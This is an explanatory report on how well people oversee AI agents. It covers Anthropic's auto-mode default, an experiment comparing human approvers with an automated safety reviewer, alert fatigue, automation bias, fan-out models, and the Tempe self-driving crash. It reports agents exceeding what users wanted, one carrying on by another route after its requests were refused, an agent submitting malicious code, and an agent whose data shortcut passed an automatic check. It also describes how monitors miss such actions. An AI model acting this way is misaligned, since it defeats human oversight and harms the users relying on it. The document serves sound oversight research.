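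From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in auto mode by default, unless the user had chosen another setting. Large companies on enterprise plans still had to opt in at first. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on these plans the following week, which extended the change beyond programming.

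Anthropic justified the switch by arguing that users had come to approve actions out of habit. They approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. In a controlled experiment, the automated reviewer also caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Under the new default, no person has to approve an ordinary action. Users are on the loop while they watch and can interrupt, and out of the loop when they step away. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude cannot make progress, the program escalates by asking for manual approval again, which brings a person back into the loop. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

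A person may also keep an approval gate later in the process. At the software company Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, engineers let agents run in auto mode and then receive finished pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they are added to the main code. These engineers may be out of the loop for hundreds of commands but still approve the one action that puts the result into use. A supplier company has no such gate if the agent's commands include sending the money.

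The change of default also affects how to interpret later usage figures. In February, Anthropic noted that its settings pushed new users towards approving each action. The settings now push them towards automatic approval, so a rise in its use after August is evidence of Anthropic's choice of default at least as much as of users' trust.

### A company with more agent hours than human hours

The fullest picture of one workplace comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, published in October. The researchers used personnel records, agent logs, calendars, messages and hiring scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

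By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research teams, the ratio was 19 to one. The ratio can exceed one because agents run in parallel. Someone who keeps six agents running through an eight-hour day generates 48 agent hours.

The six-to-one figure is approximate. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), it is the total running time of these sessions, excluding waits longer than 30 minutes, divided by employees' working hours, assumed to be 40 a week each. Shorter waits are apparently still counted, so some of the agents' "work" may be idle time. If employees work more than 40 hours a week, the true ratio is lower.

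Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agent output.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long each employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute, and gives the results by department.

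| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so no engineer at Anthropic could read all of the agents' output. Good oversight doesn't require that, since much of the output is intermediate work that a test or a summary can cover. But someone or something has to select what people see, because a person on the loop can't follow everything the agents do.

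The agents are poor at making that selection. One engineer complained that they ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with emergencies. Hochstein connects this with an old finding from automation research that a machine needs some model of what people are doing to know when to interrupt them. If the supplier company's agent flagged a misspelt street name and a new bank account in the same way, the clerk would have to open both to learn which one mattered.

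Employees have responded by making agent management a job in itself. This "meta-work" includes writing specifications for runs with several agents, setting one agent to review another and building monitors. It rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes this share of sessions as a share of employees' time. Dominguez reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 over a year. People are shifting their effort to setting the rules before a run and checking the output afterwards.

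Hochstein objects that the study does not address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, while an agent waiting for an answer uses little computing power. If an invoice is due in 30 days, a three-hour wait for the clerk costs the supplier company nothing. The waiting time may also include the time a person spends reading and thinking about the agent's work, in which case part of the 80% is the oversight itself. Waiting matters when it delays something the company needs, but a high idle share alone is a poor reason to remove an approval gate.

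Bot Mutiny reports that researchers outside Anthropic interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, and notes that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Even if every number is right, Anthropic is an extreme case, because its staff build the agents and described constant pressure to use them for everything.

### The gap between OpenAI's staff and its customers

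OpenAI's data show how much agent use in such a workplace can differ from ordinary use. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, compares three groups of Codex users in the first half of 2026: people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own workers. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in those six months, and more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

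A later article that shares the paper's main title, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), breaks the figures down by group. About 64% of personal users and 67% of organisational users never ran agents in parallel. Among OpenAI's workers, only about 11% ran only one agent at a time, and 29% regularly oversaw five or more. The top 1% of internal users generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. That equals two and a half agents running around the clock, which is too much for anyone to watch as it happens.

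Customers are handing over larger tasks too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that about a quarter of personal users in a sample had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. That share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. A model estimated the task lengths, and users counted after a single large request, so the figure describes what people have tried more than how they usually work.

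Part of the gap between staff and customers comes from access, since OpenAI's workers have no usage limits and plenty of colleagues to learn from. Customers may soon work as OpenAI's staff do now if cost and training are what hold them back, but the gap will close more slowly if they keep to one agent because their work is harder to check. The usage data fit both explanations. Adoption is certainly spreading. Among active users of ChatGPT and Codex at outside organisations, almost none used Codex in August 2025, but about 17% did in June 2026.

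### Other kinds of work

Figures on coding agents are a poor guide to other work, mainly because software is unusually easy to check. A programmer can run the code, test it, compare versions and undo a bad change before release. Anthropic makes the same point about its February study, warning that an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take great effort to verify, so trust may grow more slowly there. The supplier company has this problem, since a phone call to the supplier may be the only way to learn that a new account belongs to a thief.

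The February study also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Software engineering made up nearly half of them, and no other field had more than a few per cent. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a much looser standard than approval of each action. That figure is also an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labelled them as having human involvement. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. If that pattern holds, human involvement will decline as companies give agents more complicated work.

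Surveys of companies suggest closer supervision than the coding data do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. That survey predates the latest models, but the practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed in spring 2026 still mostly kept a person in the loop. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Interviews with one vendor's customers can illustrate such changes but can't establish how common they are.

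Robotaxi companies, which offer a comparison from outside office work, sometimes disclose how many cars each remote assistant serves. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said the company had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time. In February 2026, its competitor Waymo told US senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

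The two ratios come from different companies that may count differently, so they do not show a trend. They also leave out other staff, such as the people who retrieve stranded cars. But Cruise's figures show that the ratio is limited by how often cars need help. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time keep an assistant busy for 30% of a shift, and twenty cars that each need it 4% of the time take up 80%. An assistant with 43 cars would reach the same 80% if each car needed help just under 2% of the time. A company can therefore give each assistant more cars only as fast as the cars need less help, unless it lets the cars wait longer for an answer.

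## How well do people catch bad actions when they approve each one?

In the largest test so far, people who reviewed an agent's commands one at a time let most of the dangerous ones through, while an automated reviewer stopped most of them. People do better when a request describes the action's consequences in plain language, and they object far more often to an agent's plans than to its individual commands.

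### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making automated review the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

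Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
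| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the human tester and the reviewer to allow a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so the tester would have added about 0.6 of a percentage point.

A second check helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes, and here their mistakes overlapped. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They refused only 6, so the commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The combined figure also assumes that adding a reviewer wouldn't change how testers behave. They might read more carefully if they saw only the doubtful requests, or less carefully if they believed the requests had already been checked.

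A reviewer could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, so its false alarms matter too. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives one for an earlier version. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so its high catch rate does not come from blocking indiscriminately.

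Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the moment for the swap. People who click through quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would exaggerate the fall. But a long run of prompts can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

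### Does the result carry over to real work?

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it than someone whose own database is at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that the danger was planted. A swapped-in command did not arise from the agent's work, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like a sensible next step. Anthropic's earlier account includes a harder test, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted while trying to help. The reviewer model missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a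 proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

The user knows whether they meant that. Testers working on someone else's project had little such knowledge, so the experiment probably understates what a project's owner can add. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, which confirms that people do catch some real mistakes, but cases collected this way can't be used to estimate what share they catch. Anthropic itself wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression".

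Anthropic sells both the agent and the reviewer, and it used the experiment to justify a change that makes its product faster to use, so an outside group should repeat the test. But the reviewer did more than six times better than the testers, and only a very large flaw in the experiment's design would produce a gap of that size.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and used a model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

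These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its system flags each kind. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and missed no serious harm. Serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking based on flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the riskiness of their work.

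Those sessions were only loosely "manual approval", because many users had allow-rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm may therefore have come from actions that nobody approved. The field comparison agrees with the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, alert fatigue. Electronic record systems warn clinicians about drug interactions and remind them of tests and vaccinations. Across studies, clinicians override 49% to 96% of these alerts.

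In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The first explanation was that clinicians are overloaded, and accept fewer alerts when many arrive at once, when many are uninformative, or when the work is heavy or complex. The second was that clinicians become desensitised, responding well to a new alert at first and then gradually ceasing to notice it.

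The results mostly supported the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. The number of visits made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The study is observational, and Ancker and colleagues could not tell which overrides were mistakes. Still, it suggests that a busy schedule does less harm than frequent requests that carry little information.

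Coding agents often ask for permission many times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

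Refusing a request can also seem pointless. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The paper also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. So if the supplier company's clerk approves 5,000 payments in a row, the clerk's workload may explain that record as much as the agent's reliability does.

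### Automation bias

Fatigue might explain why testers' performance fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it started at 17%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect how people judge even the first request. A permission prompt is partly a suggestion, because the agent has already chosen the command.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes their study as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

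| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The same radiologists read both kinds of case, so differences between readers can't explain the drop. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases with misleading suggestions right. The researchers invented the suggestions and deliberately made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the percentages don't predict how doctors would do with a real product.

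People trained to use AI can also be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

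The radiologists could see the evidence and were qualified to read it, but a programmer looking at a long command may lack both the information and the expertise to judge it. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show which testers deferred to the agent and which didn't understand the command or never read it.

### What people do object to

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many Claude Code users approve them by reflex. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless. If 3% of commands were bad and users refused exactly those, they would approve 97% without making a mistake. The experiment is better evidence, because everyone knew which command was bad.

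The 39% rejection rate for the agent's plans also needs careful interpretation, because someone who rejects a plan may just want something different, without having spotted any danger. But it does show that users don't agree to everything an agent proposes. A plan usually arrives before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language, and the user can judge better than anyone whether it is what they wanted.

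Developers give similar reasons for stepping in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

The survey also suggests that developers who review code carefully can still approve actions carelessly. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). This was still true after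 Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without scrutiny. This finding relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and developers who inspect diffs may simply be more careful people.

People also catch obvious problems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault. In interviews held before the experiment, one person admitted to not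 looking at much of what the agent does "unless it is not working". The €18,000 payment to a fraudster's account is also a hidden defect, since the invoice matches the order and the bank accepts the transfer.

Human reviewers sometimes stop serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the maintainer of an open-source project refused malicious code from an agent the institute was testing.

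### Should approval of every action go?

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that human approval is not the gold standard companies take it for. He told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions in a tight loop start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). The explanation is what safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance, in which people skip a step, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal. Brandwine compares this with hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones.

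Amazon relies on automated guardrails, narrow permissions and complete logs instead of a person at every step. Each agent has its own identity, and the employee who deployed it is accountable for what it does. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer this approach, because it sells the infrastructure for running agents in large numbers and human approval slows them down. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* lists Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing. Google and Microsoft sell agents too, so their agreement adds little independent support.

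Brandwine is criticizing repetitive approval rather than all human review, and Amazon itself added human review earlier the same year. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported in March that Amazon was responding to a series of failures on its retail website. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the response as extra reviews of AI-assisted changes by senior engineers. By Amazon's account, only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and in that one the person in the loop was an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

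Amazon's two positions are compatible because a senior engineer who examines a whole change has more context than someone answering their fortieth approval prompt of the afternoon, and has not already accepted the agent's advice.

Critics of current tools reply that tests like Anthropic's measure badly designed approval steps rather than human judgement. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers design oversight around the agent's processing rather than around what a person needs in order to decide. Users must do their own work while following a fast, dense record of the agent's steps and foreseeing the consequences of each one. The paper does not discuss Anthropic's experiment, but its argument applies to it. Workplaces can make the problem worse. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant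 Dan Leiva says that companies often give reviewers no real authority, and that people will not stop a process if they expect a penalty for it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a better interface would not be enough, because prolonged use of agents erodes the skills and attention that oversight depends on, and no interface can fully eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence that requiring approval matters. In this preregistered study, 113 Americans who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions on a day of travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts explained each action in plain language, including any recipient, amount or private data. The 34 people who had to approve every action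 blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per action.

That is far better than 13.6%, but the two tests differ in more than their wording. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so people were often reminded to pay attention, and they saw far fewer than 50 prompts. Some of the approvals were also reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few travellers would mind. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was away. A fair comparison would test both kinds of prompt with the same dangerous actions.

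Results from Yan's other two groups suggest that asking people less often isn't enough. In one group, participants set standing rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. In the other, an automated reviewer let through eight harmless actions out of 18 and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. An automated reviewer that identifies every bad action may therefore stop only about half of them if it leaves the decision to a person.

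## Can a person who only watches step in when needed?

People on the loop can usually step in when trouble develops slowly, is easy to recognise and has a known remedy. They often fail when harm arrives within seconds, when nothing alerts them to it, or when they no longer have the understanding or skill to fix the problem. Much of the evidence comes from factories, drones and cars, where people have supervised machines for far longer than they have supervised AI agents.

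### Is there enough time?

To prevent harm, a watcher has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and act. Counting from the moment the fault begins, these steps together must take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the clerk at the supplier company checks the two-hour payment queue once an hour. At worst, the clerk sees the €18,000 payment after 60 minutes, spends 40 minutes reaching the packaging supplier by phone and takes one minute to cancel. That adds up to 101 minutes, which leaves 19 to spare. If a meeting keeps the clerk from the screen for 90 minutes, the total rises to 131 and the payment goes out before the clerk can cancel it. The clerk could still stop it in time by cancelling first and phoning afterwards, which is reasonable because a late payment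 does little harm. When stopping an action does little harm, a watcher can act on a suspicion and do most of the investigating afterwards.

A person watching an agent can't step in when the harm is almost instant. An agent removing duplicate supplier records might run a command that deletes the whole database in two seconds. Nobody can read the command, recognize the mistake and reach a stop button in that time, however closely they are watching. A backup helps because it delays the point at which the harm becomes irreversible. If the agent hasn't also deleted last night's backup, the company can restore it and lose only a day's entries.

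The difficulty with a slow accounting error is noticing it. Say an agent records each new machine as an everyday expense instead of an asset, and the company files its accounts 90 days after the first wrong entry. Correcting the entries takes a day, so there are weeks to spare for understanding the problem and acting on it. But each entry looks normal and the totals balance, so a clerk could watch the screen all day and see nothing wrong. An accountant who examines a sample of entries every month will probably find the error in time, but a check that comes only after filing will be too late.

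Harm often does not become irreversible at a single moment. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small early mistake, such as misreading a file, can compound as an agent builds on it. The mistake may therefore become hard to correct well before the result looks wrong.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

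| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, and holds back braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
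| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to respond in a real emergency. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond. This operator looked up with about one second left, which was too late. An alert at the start of the delay would have come only a fraction of a second earlier, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the crash either. The operator needed to be watching the road already to have enough time to respond.

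The operator was streaming a video on a phone and had looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Investigators ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the fatal crash, but it also called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means paying too little attention to an automated system because it rarely fails. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often.

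Uber had made the operator's job harder by cutting each car's crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, to avoid possible radar interference. When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. The crash shows that a trained person with a clear view may provide little protection when a company removes the other safeguards, though one crash can't show how often human monitors fail.

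### How many agents can one person watch?

The Tempe operator watched one machine. People who supervise AI agents often watch several. Roboticists call the number of robots one person can manage the fan-out, and they have a formula for it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

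Each robot goes through a cycle of NT + IT and needs the person for IT of it, so it takes up a share of the person's time equal to IT / (NT + IT). The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole of the person's time:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If an agent can run alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, it takes up five of every 50 minutes of a person's time, so one person can supervise ten such agents. After helping the first, the person spends 45 minutes helping the other nine, and by then the first needs help again.

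Doubling the neglect time to 90 minutes raises the fan-out to 19, and so does halving the interaction time to two and a half minutes. A company that wants each clerk to supervise more agents can therefore gain as much from agents that explain their problems quickly as from agents that run longer unattended.

Ten agents is the limit only if their requests for help never overlap. If the two times vary randomly around their averages, several agents will sometimes need help at once, and at other times none will. In a standard queueing model with ten agents, the person is busy 83% of the time, and each request waits an average of about ten minutes before the five minutes of help begin. With seven agents, the person is busy 64% of the time and the average wait falls to about five minutes. Research on drone operators suggests that performance suffers significantly once people are busy more than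 70% of the time, so seven is a more realistic limit than ten.

The formula also wrongly treats the two times as fixed. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer as robots are added. If supervising ten agents adds three minutes of choosing and recalling to each five-minute intervention, the fan-out falls from ten to between six and seven.

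Neglect time can be shorter in use than in a test. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a simulated robot a goal and timing how long it kept making progress, but these figures were consistently too high. In practice, people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and assigned shorter tasks when they didn't trust a robot with longer ones. An agent that can work for 45 minutes in a test may likewise have a shorter neglect time in use if its user checks on it after 15. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they report is more accurate than earlier ones, which commonly rely on neglect time.

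### Failures that nobody announces

An agent that goes wrong without asking for help can wait much longer for it than one that has asked and is in a queue. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports this finding from an experiment with simulated drones. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. They had to change the drones' routes as conditions changed, with one of four levels of help from the computer. At the highest level, operators were on the loop for arming and firing the weapons, because the computer did both itself unless they vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

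Cummings and Mitchell recorded how long drones waited and why. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Queues and the time that operators took to work out a solution made up the rest. The researchers then added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Here WT covers time in the queue and time before anyone notices the problem. Including these delays lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36%, for operators who only had to veto, and 67%, depending on the computer's help. In the example above, an average wait of ten minutes would cut the limit from ten agents to four.

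These percentages are rough, because only three people worked at each level of help. The new formula also counts the time a drone spends waiting as operator time, so it can understate how many drones a person could serve when delays do no harm. It is better suited to work where delays cause harm, such as flying a drone out of danger. The large share of unnoticed problems is more worrying for people who supervise AI agents, since an agent that has misunderstood its task will usually keep going and appear to be working normally.

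More help from the computer didn't always free up operators' attention. At one level of assistance, the computer highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones that needed them at that moment. A dashboard that prompts the clerk to tidy up next week's payments could likewise distract them from a payment about to go out.

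Agents can reduce silent failures by asking more questions, but a person can answer only so many. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have settled alone may delay one that only the person can answer. In the model, giving an agent more work that it can do without help can also lead it to ask sooner, because it loses less time waiting for an answer if it has other work to do. The extra work may therefore cause the agent to take up more of its supervisor's attention.

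### Looking without understanding

Even a watcher with plenty of time and attention may not understand what is happening. Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. Researchers call these levels perception, comprehension and projection. A clerk who notices a new account number on an invoice has perceived the change. Comprehension is realising that the account may belong to a thief, and projection is realising that the agent will pay the same account again next month.

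In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects situation awareness. Participants made decisions in a navigation task at one of five levels of control. They decided alone, received advice from an expert system (a program that reaches decisions by applying stored rules), approved the system's choice, could veto it, or left the decision entirely to the system. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to carry on without it.

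After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had been working by hand. Their slower decisions coincided with lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively receiving the answer.

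This was a laboratory task, so the size of the delay is a poor guide to delays in other work. But the pattern suggests that looking at the screen is not enough to keep a person ready to step in. A camera like the one Uber installed can detect when an operator looks away, but not when the operator looks at the road or the payment queue without thinking about it.

AI agents add to the problem because they produce so much to follow. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a system of five agents a fairly simple question: which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer it. At 250 words a minute, the log takes 29 minutes to read. A clerk who had to read a log that long before each decision would spend about a quarter of the two-hour queue on one payment.

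Checking only the result is quicker but can miss a fault in how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average speed for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. With a less typical fly, the answer would have been wrong.

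An expert can sometimes check an agent's work at a glance. For another task in the same laboratory, the lead researcher plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But an agent can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible plot. The check also works only if the supervisor has learned how flies walk. The laboratory reviews runs afterwards instead of watching them live, so these cases show what a watcher would have to notice but not how often such faults occur.

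### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. She was writing about process control in places such as chemical plants and steelworks, but most of her argument applies to AI agents too.

A designer who regards people as unreliable tries to automate their work. But designers also make mistakes, which can become a major source of trouble once the system is running. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over, or call for help, when it fails.

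Bainbridge cites research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. The operator must also judge whether the computer is controlling the process properly, even though the company automated it because the computer does this better than the operator did. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, a person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

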